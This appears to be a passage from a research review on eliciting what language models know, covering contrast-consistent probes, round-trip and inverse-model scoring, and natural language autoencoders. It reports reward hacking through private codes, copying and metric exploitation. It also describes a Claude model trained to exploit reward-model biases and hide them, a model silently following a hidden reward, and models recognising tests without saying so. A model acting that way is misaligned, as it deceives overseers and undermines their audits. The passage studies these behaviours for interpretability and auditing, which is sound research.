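The probes in the experiments with Alice may have found a representation of somebody's beliefs. However, when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. In either case, the probe doesn't measure what the model knows about the review.

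CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. In Burns and colleagues' original experiments, a PCA-based method was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's performance seems to come from the contrast pairs, and the consistency requirement adds little.

### Whether truth stands out

A defender of CCS can accept the theorems and reply that training still tends to find the truth. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model behave consistently under negation, and that truth is prominent in its activations. Burns added that if a few other features do pass, researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and all of these beliefs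 are roughly consistent under negation. They expect stricter logical checks to have the same problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the hidden assumption to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, so that CCS works only if the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

A preference for simplicity might also favour honest reporters, much as it seems to favour correct mappings between images. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to locate human concepts in the predictor. The penalty fails if the predictor represents the world in very unfamiliar terms, since finding "the number of people in the room" in a simulation of atoms or quantum fields could be more complicated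 than imitating a person. They were more hopeful about penalising computation, because a direct translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. These arguments make honest reporters more plausible when the predictor uses roughly human concepts, but they help least with the unfamiliar predictors that motivated the problem.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for consistency among the labels themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization, chooses a label yᵢ for every example xᵢ to make

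α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

as large as possible. P is the probability that the language model gives to a label after reading the other examples with their labels, I is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. Giving every example the same label would make each one easy to predict. The count of contradictions guards against this, since two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct. The search starts from a few random labels, adds and revises others, and sometimes accepts a worse set early on to avoid getting stuck.

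Models fine-tuned on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels at checking mathematics solutions and recognising common misconceptions, and better than models trained on labels from crowd workers. The method failed when the desired concept wasn't already prominent in the model. For example, it couldn't recover an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The examples also have to fit into the model's context window together. These results are much stronger than those of CCS, but they too depend on the intended concept standing out. The logical check rules out constant labels, but it doesn't rule out labels that express the coherent opinions of somebody other than the model.

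Evaluating any such method requires some true labels. Denamganaï points out that to label statements about a model's internal state as true or false, an experiment must either solve the latent-knowledge problem or assume it is already solved. Researchers can check statements about the text the model has read, but not statements about what it plans or intends, which matter most for oversight. Natural language autoencoders face the same difficulty. They reward a description of an activation when a second model can rebuild the activation from it, much as the contest entrants proposed.

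## Scoring a language model's output by how well it can be inverted

Several methods for language models resemble those contest entries, except that the second model has to recover the first one's input. They rate an output y for an input x by

s(x, y) = log P(x | y),

the log-probability that a model assigns to x after reading only y. This is inverse-model scoring. In the terms of a round trip, the model that writes y is the forward map, and the model that recovers x, called the inverse model, is the backward map.

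The idea is older than today's language models. Search engines can rank documents by the probability of the query given the document, an approach that *PaRaDe* (2023) links to work from 1998. *Bring Your Own KG* (2023) uses the same kind of score to choose among a language model's outputs. This takes little compute, because the inverse model reads x once instead of generating it. Other methods generate a reconstruction with the inverse model and then measure its similarity to x. In *CCQA* (2025), a small language model writes several solutions to a problem. The method regenerates a question from each solution and can then pick the solution whose question is closest to the original.

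### When repeating the question scores best

Suppose a model answers a million questions, and 1,000 of them are "What is the capital of Australia?" The table gives invented counts for four of its replies. For each reply y, P(y) is the fraction of all million replies that were y, and the inverse score P(x | y) is the fraction of those y replies that answered this question, x.

| Reply | Uses in total | Uses for this question | Inverse score | Inverse score × P(y) |
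|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 0.000500 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 400 | 300 | 75% | 0.000300 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | 80 | 60 | 75% | 0.000060 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 20 | 19 | 95% | 0.000019 |

Repeating the question gets the highest inverse score. The one-word correct answer gets the lowest, because "Canberra" also answers other questions, such as where the Australian parliament sits. The true and false sentences tie, since they reveal the question equally well.

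Multiplying by P(y) reverses the order, because the model rarely replies with a question. But by Bayes' rule,

P(x | y) · P(y) = P(y | x) · P(x),

and P(x) is the same for every reply. The product therefore ranks the replies exactly as the original model did, and the inverse score adds nothing. It can add something if the probabilities come from different models, or if P(y) gets less weight. With P(x | y) · P(y)^w, the full correct sentence ranks first for any w between about 0.08 and 0.68. Classical dual learning gave its language model a relative weight of only about 0.005, which would be too little here.

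It also matters which text P(y) describes. If P(y) describes web text, the question may be as common as the full answer, so multiplying by P(y) would still rank the repeated question above the correct sentence.

A three-word limit, by contrast, excludes everything in the table except "Canberra". But "Capital of Australia?" also has three words, and would probably identify the question better than "Canberra" does. Limits are more useful when the input is much longer than the limit, as with a page of code or a photograph.

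These rankings show what the score favours among given replies. Whether training on the score leads to copying also depends on which outputs the model generates and which of the two maps the training changes.

### Describing code and writing it again

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) uses the round trip to test models without training them. A model describes a piece of code in words. The same model, with a different prompt, then tries to write the missing piece again from the description and the surrounding code. The score is the share of attempts that pass the program's existing tests, averaged over three descriptions of each piece.

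A model may be able to infer the missing code from the surrounding code alone, so Allamanis and colleagues subtracted the pass rate when the description was just "TODO: Implement." and called the difference the forward lift. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the weakest model passed 8.3 percent of the round trips with a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions didn't help it. The strongest passed 40.2 percent with a lift of 30.4 points. However, the lift can't detect whether a model copied the code into its description, because the full code would be the most useful description.

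Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters, mainly to stop wordy models from gaining an advantage. The limit also makes copying the code harder, but doesn't rule it out. In a second test on 58 open-source projects, the missing pieces were 32 to 384 characters long, so the shorter ones would have fit within the limit. They considered copying unlikely in models with ordinary training, which usually follow the instruction to describe the code, but warned that it could arise naturally if someone trained a model on the score.

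As an independent check, they compared the scores of seven models with the share of problems each solved from a human-written description. The correlation was 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-science problems. The models differed greatly in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the pattern also held among three versions of PaLM 2 with the same number of parameters.

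Human references can be wrong. In one code edit, a programmer replaced "localhost" with "127.0.0.1", but the accompanying human comment was about checking whether a program had finished. The model's three descriptions of the edit shared almost no words with the comment, yet each was enough to reproduce the edit exactly.

### Finding instructions for existing answers

Instruction back-translation uses a round trip to make training data. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with the language model LLaMA and 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer, and used it to write instructions for 502,133 passages from web pages. They fine-tuned another copy as an assistant that follows instructions, and used it to rate each new pair on a five-point scale. They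 then trained the assistant to produce the web passage from the generated instruction, and used the improved assistant to rate the pairs again.

As in back-translation between languages, the target is human text, and a separate, fixed model writes the instructions, so the two models can't develop a private code. The assistant judges quality directly and doesn't compute how well the passage can be recovered, so its ratings aren't inverse scores.

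Li and colleagues saw no improvement from training on unfiltered pairs, however many they used, but saw steady gains from training on the best-rated pairs. About 42,000 pairs passed the strictest filter. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), which builds on the method, calls the filtering step critical.

GPT-4 rated answers from the 65-billion-parameter version of the resulting model above those of text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, 83.7 percent of the time. The figure for Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples, was 71.8 percent. Human raters' preferences were roughly consistent with GPT-4's ratings. The 33-billion-parameter version's score rose from 49.5 to 55.4 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but fell from 82.2 to 74.5 percent on questions about everyday physics.

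### Judging captions by the pictures they produce

In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) rated image captions by turning them back into images. They used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate an image from each caption, then measured its visual similarity to the original. To rate generated images, they used LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe each one and compared the description with the original prompt.

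Both inverse models are separate from the models being compared and stay frozen. Copying is also hard, because a caption has at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words) and can't contain a photograph's pixels.

Bahng and colleagues collected captions from 11 models and images from four, and turned the scores into 866,000 comparisons between a better and a worse output. They then trained a reward model r on these comparisons with the loss

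−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the preferred output and σ converts the difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model sees the image and the text together and doesn't need to reconstruct anything. The version trained on both kinds of comparison agreed with outside judgements more often than the raw scores that had produced its training data:

| Outside judgement | Raw cycle score | Trained reward model | Best other measure tested |
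|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, average of five collections | 58.9% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| Captions rated by three other AI models | 56.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% |
| Generated images rated by people | 52.5% | 55.5% | 64.1% |

One likely reason is that a single reconstruction gives a noisy score. In one example, the caption mentioned a red bird next to a blue berry. The generator drew a suitable picture, but its layout resembled a photograph of a blue bird more closely than the correct photograph, so the blue bird got the higher raw score. Such errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. They aren't the whole explanation, because averaging the raw score over several reconstructions stopped helping after about five and never matched the reward model. The form of training also mattered. A reward model trained to predict the exact scores reached only 41.9 percent on the caption test, while one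 trained on comparisons drawn from the same kind of data reached 58.0 percent.

The scores still contain systematic errors. Bahng and colleagues show one case where a faithful image lost because the captioning model invented details, and another where a detailed caption lost to a short one because the image generator made a mistake. The visual similarity measure also tends to favour matching foregrounds over matching backgrounds.

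They also used the comparisons to train generators with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. This raised the captioning model Qwen-VL-Chat's score on a test of detailed captions from 26.5 to 30.6. Training it on a slightly larger set of preferences from GPT-4V gave 28.0, but did better on a test for invented details. All the comparisons came from existing models, so new wordings the captioner produced during training were not scored by how well the image generator decoded them. This makes a private code between the two less likely than with a live reward.

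### Hiding one number

A correct answer often contains too little information to recover the question. If a box holds 3 red and 5 blue balls, the total is 8, but 8 is also the answer to many other questions. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the input x into a known part xₖ and a hidden part xᵤ, and rewards an answer y if the model can recover xᵤ from y and xₖ. In this example, the model would be told that there are 3 red balls and 8 in total, and would have to work out the number of blue balls.

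The same language model answers both questions. The stated objective rewards only the original answer, but training also changes the inverse model because the two tasks share all their parameters.

She et al. use a geometry problem about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13 and whose inscribed circle has radius 6. The correct answer, the product of two of the triangle's sides, is 468. Given this answer, the model recovered the hidden radii 69.1 percent of the time, but it never recovered them from the wrong answers 108 and 312.

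A wrong answer can still pass if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. The correct formula for this triangle is six times the product of the two radii. A model that used four times the product would answer 312, and dividing 312 by 4 and by the known radius, 6, would return the hidden 13. This would be another case of relabelling, although it did not happen in the reported example.

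She and colleagues made the reward more reliable by filtering the hidden-number questions. They sampled several answers to each original question, and kept a hidden-number question only if exactly one of these answers led back to the hidden number. This excludes questions that any answer would pass, but the answer that passes may still be wrong. On three mathematics competitions, the language model Qwen3-4B averaged 77.2 percent before training, 79.3 percent after training without filtering and 84.7 percent after training with it.

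The strongest evidence for the method is a comparison with training on correct answers. She and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on the same questions, once with their reward and once with a reward for matching the known answer. After 600 steps, both versions averaged about 35 percent. The score also improved accuracy without training. When Qwen3-4B generated several answers to competition problems and kept the one from which it could best recover the hidden numbers, its accuracy rose from 68.4 to 77.7 percent.

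Copying seems difficult here because the inverse model receives only the final answer. A model could try to encode the hidden number in that answer, but the second question presents the answer as the solution to the problem, and nothing in the stated objective rewards the inverse model for reading it differently. She and colleagues have not tested the method on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where it is less clear what to hide.

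### Translation, where copying would pay

She and her colleagues also applied the method to translation. Here the model has to recover the whole sentence, and the reward is the BLEU score of the recovered text, so copying the sentence could earn the maximum reward.

Over 756 pairings of 28 languages, the translation model Seed-X-7B nevertheless improved from 28.8 to 30.3 BLEU against human references, and from 87.0 to 89.1 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Human experts rated the trained model about as highly as GPT-4o, but they did not rate the untrained version. The researchers also collected 7,000 parallel sentences to support the experiments, so the gains may not come from monolingual text alone.

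The starting model probably helps to prevent copying, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs that the model produces. The translation training used 28,000 prompts, so one pass with 16 outputs per prompt yields 448,000 outputs. If the starting model copied its input once in a million attempts, the pass would more likely than not contain no copies. If it copied once in 10,000 attempts, the pass would contain about 45 copies, and each could receive a far higher reward than the other outputs for the same prompt.

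The reward can also penalise good translations. She et al. present two Chinese translations, both accurate, of a sentence about the West losing its knowledge of Greek. When translated back into English, one gets a BLEU score of 82 and the other 16. They take the low score as a sign that the second translation is poor, but it loses most of its points because the back-translation has "understanding" in place of "knowledge", and similar changes.

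Attia and Fikri also reward the recovery of whole sentences, but they train their model only on the second step of the round trip, translation from a language such as Wolof back into English. The reward therefore acts on the recovered English and doesn't directly favour Wolof that is easy to translate back. English-to-Wolof translation can still change because one network handles both directions. The model is also less likely to copy the English unchanged, because it learned in its original training to follow a marker for the target language.

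Attia and Fikri use chrF++ both as the reward on the recovered English and, in the final test, to compare the forward translations with human ones. The average test scores over six languages were:

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.46 | 35.47 |
| Lample and colleagues' unsupervised method | 34.34 | 37.48 |
| Round trip with ordinary likelihood training | 35.15 | 37.17 |
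| Back-translation from target-language text | 36.18 | 38.38 |
| Round trip with reinforcement learning | 36.49 | 38.18 |

The first row differs from Attia and Fikri's printed averages of 34.91 and 37.56, which do not match the individual scores in their table. Based on those scores, the smaller model gained 3.0 points, about twice the gain calculated from the printed average. The method performed about as well as back-translation but needed only English text.

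Some errors remained after training. In Friulian, a language of north-eastern Italy, the trained model turned a sentence about keeping dog treats at hand into one about bells for dogs.

The choice of similarity measure mattered. When Attia and Fikri replaced chrF++ with BLEURT, a neural network that scores similarity in meaning, the model quickly learned to produce English that scored highly on BLEURT. Its translations into Central Aymara got worse, and their chrF++ score collapsed. The model had exploited BLEURT's scoring of the recovered text, which is a different failure from copying or using a private code.

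Copying has also appeared in training without a round trip. *Translation with Thought* (2026) trained a translator with a reward for semantic similarity, and the model learned to copy source words or write vague paraphrases. The paper then added a score that compares the output with a human translation. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trains from source text alone, so it has no human translation to compare against. It instead checks that the output is in the right language and that its words correspond to words in the source. Either check would also penalise copying in a round trip.

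### Loops with weaker starting points or checks

All five methods begin with capable pretrained models. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) shows why this matters. It trains one network to explain certificates, which are formal records that a program meets its specification, and a second network to recover the certificate from the explanation. Without supervised training on reference explanations, the first network writes unintelligible text, the second gets no useful signal, and training collapses.

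A frozen inverse model avoids some of these problems, but its score still needs an outside check. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) trains a model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. A frozen model translates the Lean back into English, and the reward is the similarity between this translation and the original statement. That similarity is also the main measure of success, so a higher score could mean that the Lean is more accurate or only that the frozen model translates it back more faithfully.

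## Natural language autoencoders: explanations trained by reconstruction

Training a natural language autoencoder also involves scoring text by what an inverse model can recover from it, but the input is an activation, which nobody can read. One model describes the activation in English, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training makes the rebuilt activation more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published the method in May 2026 and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

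Earlier researchers trained models to answer questions about activations, but they could only use questions whose answers they already knew, for instance from the text that produced the activations. Training by reconstruction doesn't require known answers, so it can use activations from any text.

### Three copies of one model

The method uses three copies of the same language model:

- The target model stays frozen. It reads ordinary text, and researchers record its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
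- The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. The rescaled activation replaces the vector that normally represents that token. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in all.
- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the final token into the reconstruction ĥ.

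Training scales all activations to length 1 and tries to minimise the average squared error, E‖h − ĥ‖². Each step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets.
3. The verbalizer takes one step of reinforcement learning. The reward is minus the logarithm of the reconstruction error, so explanations that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

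Each update to the verbalizer treats the reconstructor as fixed. Over many steps, however, the reconstructor can learn any convention the verbalizer develops, which increases the verbalizer's reward for using it. The frozen image generator that Bahng and colleagues used to evaluate captions could not adapt in this way.

### Fraction of variance explained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

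FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing the average. If that error is 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

The Claude autoencoders ended with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end Nvidia chips.

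*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) repeated the training on a smaller scale with the open model Qwen3-1.7B and reached an FVE of 0.63 on web and chat text. The FVE was only 0.30 at positions in the model's own mathematical reasoning, so a good average can hide poor reconstruction on the kind of text an investigator cares about.

FVE also compares only the original and reconstructed vectors, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does.

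### Starting from readable English

A fresh copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at each cut, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. When one text broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

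The summaries are a weaker anchor than the sentence pairs used to prepare translation models, because Claude saw the text but not the activation. Each summary is therefore an educated guess about what the target model might be representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through the later training.

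The second anchor is a penalty on drift. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract from the verbalizer's objective

β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike Attia and Fikri's reference copy, this one never changes, so the penalty limits the total drift and not only its speed. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it keeps the explanations fluent.

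In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though their FVE increased. The text had become a private code, or something close to one, and it earned higher reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the later runs avoided this because language models can already partly describe their own activations, and because the warm start made the text coherent before reinforcement learning began. They expect that enough further training would eventually produce a private code, though they have not seen one in the later runs.

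### Copying the text

Repeating the original text in the explanation should work especially well because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's early layers. Given the same text, those layers can produce nearly the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found explanations that quoted whole sentences from the text. They point out that a complete copy is impossible because the training texts are longer than the 500 tokens an explanation can hold.

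That limit gives less protection than it seems to, since an activation depends heavily on the most recent words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They compared this with an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 neighbouring positions. This autoencoder reached about 0.8, and its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. The copying did not noticeably lower its scores on their other tests.

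### Tests for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by altering finished explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. Rewriting the explanation to remove contradictions and condensing it to two or three sentences each lowered the FVE much more. Both of these changes also delete information, so the researchers do not count the larger drops as clear evidence of a code.

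These tests would catch a code like the extra spaces after "singe", because a paraphrase would erase it, but they could miss a code based on which details the explanation includes. One explanation of a line about a carrot included the invented quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." If the verbalizer added a white jacket whenever an activation had some unrelated property needed for reconstruction, the French translation would still mention the jacket, and the reconstructor would still respond to it. Such a verbalizer would resemble the false reporters in the contest on latent knowledge, which hid messages in the details of an imaginary world. Removing contradictory claims lowered FVE, which is compatible with such a code but also with an ordinary loss of information.

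### Informative and often false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. They used five tasks in which they knew something that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On a classification task, for example, the score for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. A language model with access to the full text would do well on all five tasks, so the results are useful mainly for comparing stages of training.

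Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that the target model fails to report when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 question wordings, it guessed more accurately from explanations of a few activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained enough clues for a stronger model to do better.

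In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every score rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about the period of a book and about how the model had solved mathematics problems.

The explanations also contain many false claims about the text. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the writing got worse. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation gave the correct topic but cited a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Claims repeated across the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this pattern as a rule of thumb when reading explanations.

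In principle, the reconstructor could help expose confabulation, because a claim unrelated to the activation should not help rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so the change in error is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

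The second difference may explain how a false claim can earn reward. An explanation that names the wrong Korean king still gives the reconstructor the information that the text is about Korean kings, so it may produce a closer reconstruction than an explanation that names nobody. Lek and colleagues found that, in other models, unsupported details increased during training even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour.

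### Changing behaviour by editing an explanation

The strongest evidence for the method comes from facts that the reconstruction loss does not measure, such as what the target model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model did go on to rhyme with "rabbit". They then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference Δ between them gave a direction in which to push the model:

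h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. They applied the push only at the end of the first line. When it was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence against relabelling. If the trained pair had used "rabbit" for something else, replacing it with "mouse" probably wouldn't have put a mouse in the poem. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push might simply have made that word more likely.

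A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt showed a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations and steered the model in the resulting direction. This made odd answers more common, and steering in a random direction had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

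They take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief that influences which number the model chooses. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the push gives the model the content of the edit, much as a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised would. The altered state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three would respond alike to the push.

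Vitenko used edited explanations to shorten a model's reasoning. At 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to generate text questioning its work, Vitenko replaced the part of the explanation that predicted the next words with a prediction that the derivation would continue. Applying the average of the resulting directions at paragraph breaks cut the text generated on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 45.8 percent, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written sentences would have worked as well. Steering depends on how the reconstructor interprets two texts, so it is better evidence that the reconstructor can interpret ordinary English than that the verbalizer's original explanation was accurate.

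### A fault in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations referred to Russian before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the first possible clue, the word "vodka", to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different reply language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the reply and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

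This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched for such examples and found them. The faulty data existed independently of the autoencoder, so a convention between the verbalizer and the reconstructor could not have produced this confirmation. One success doesn't show how often such leads are correct, but it fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' recommendation to generate hypotheses this way and then check them by other means.

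Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on a less direct check when they used the explanations to detect whether a model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned it. The share was 26 percent on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1 percent in real conversations. It tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format would vary in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

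### The audit of a misaligned model

Researchers knew one model's hidden motive because they had trained it to have that motive. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the invented study claimed that reward models preferred such recipes.

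Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, various tools to investigate this model. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd habits came from knowledge of reward-model biases. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

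The autoencoder was trained on generic text that did not mention the invented study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned about the study. When the verbalizer explained an activation from a recipe with chocolate, it may have supplied the connection to reward models from its own weights. The explanation helps an auditor either way, but it would not show that the activation itself contained the motive.

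Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. The explanations did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. They also did not help when agents could search only the pretraining documents, where a query such as "reward model" turned up the invented study almost immediately. When agents also had the data from later stages of training, they mainly searched that data, and the explanations raised their success rate.

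Anthropic has continued to use the method in audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it pointed to cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader not mentioned in the prompt or the output.

### Chalnev's version

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. The method describes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B in at most 128 tokens. Its warm start used about 50,000 examples, in which the model answered questions about activations or predicted nearby words. Reinforcement learning then rewarded cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations and penalized drift from the base model.

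The cosine similarity reached about 0.8, which is not comparable to an FVE of 0.8. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 means a squared error of 0.4. The corresponding FVE depends on the error from always guessing the average. If that error is 1, the FVE is 0.6, but if the activations already resemble one another and the error is 0.5, the FVE is only 0.2.

Chalnev tested whether the descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. For 95.7 percent of 1,000 activations, the version rebuilt from the description was closer to its own original than to any of the other 999. The descriptions could still be wrong about the text. In a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description of the activation at "She" kept the kind of event but changed the person and the objects, describing Sarah giving away marbles.

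On six yes-or-no classification tasks, linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, did better than a language model that read the descriptions. On the task of identifying a text's language, the descriptions gave 51 to 55 percent accuracy, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Adding multilingual text to the training raised this to between 79 and 86 percent.

The gap was clearest in arithmetic. Chalnev took activations from the end of prompts such as "4 * 7 = ". The descriptions mostly contained common numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, and never gave the exact answer to problems with two-digit numbers. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit of the answer every time.

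The verbalizer gets little reconstruction reward for reporting such a digit. If the digit accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the activations, describing it perfectly can raise the FVE by at most 0.01, however important the digit is to the calculation. A probe can be trained to find the digit without having to account for the other 99 percent of the variance.

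## Do reconstruction-trained explanations tell the truth?

Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This definition is practical because nobody knows in advance what an activation means, but an explanation that meets it may still be false. Several audits in 2026 tested whether such explanations were true, mostly using the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The explanations identified activations almost perfectly, yet most of their claims had no support in the text.

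### A warm start on false statements

Zhang and Turner tested how much the explanations depend on Claude's warm-start guesses. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and varied only the instructions to Claude. Both Denamganaï and Lek and colleagues cite this experiment.

In the mildest version, Zhang and Turner added the same sentence to every guess, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with that sentence. Reinforcement learning then removed it within 100 of 780 steps. The sentence took up part of the 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, since it was the same for every activation. They also had Claude include a love of Carthage in its descriptions. After 200 steps, only 0.6 percent of explanations still mentioned the city.

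In another version, Claude had to write only false statements related to the text. For an announcement of a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Unlike the sentence about Carthage, these falsehoods varied with the text, so they could still help identify the activation. The table shows the fraction of variance explained (FVE) and the share of claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged to be true of the text:

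| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed almost all of the reconstruction gap between the two autoencoders, but the ordinary one still made about ten times as many true claims. False statements can help reconstruction if they vary consistently with the text, because the reconstructor can learn what each one stands for.

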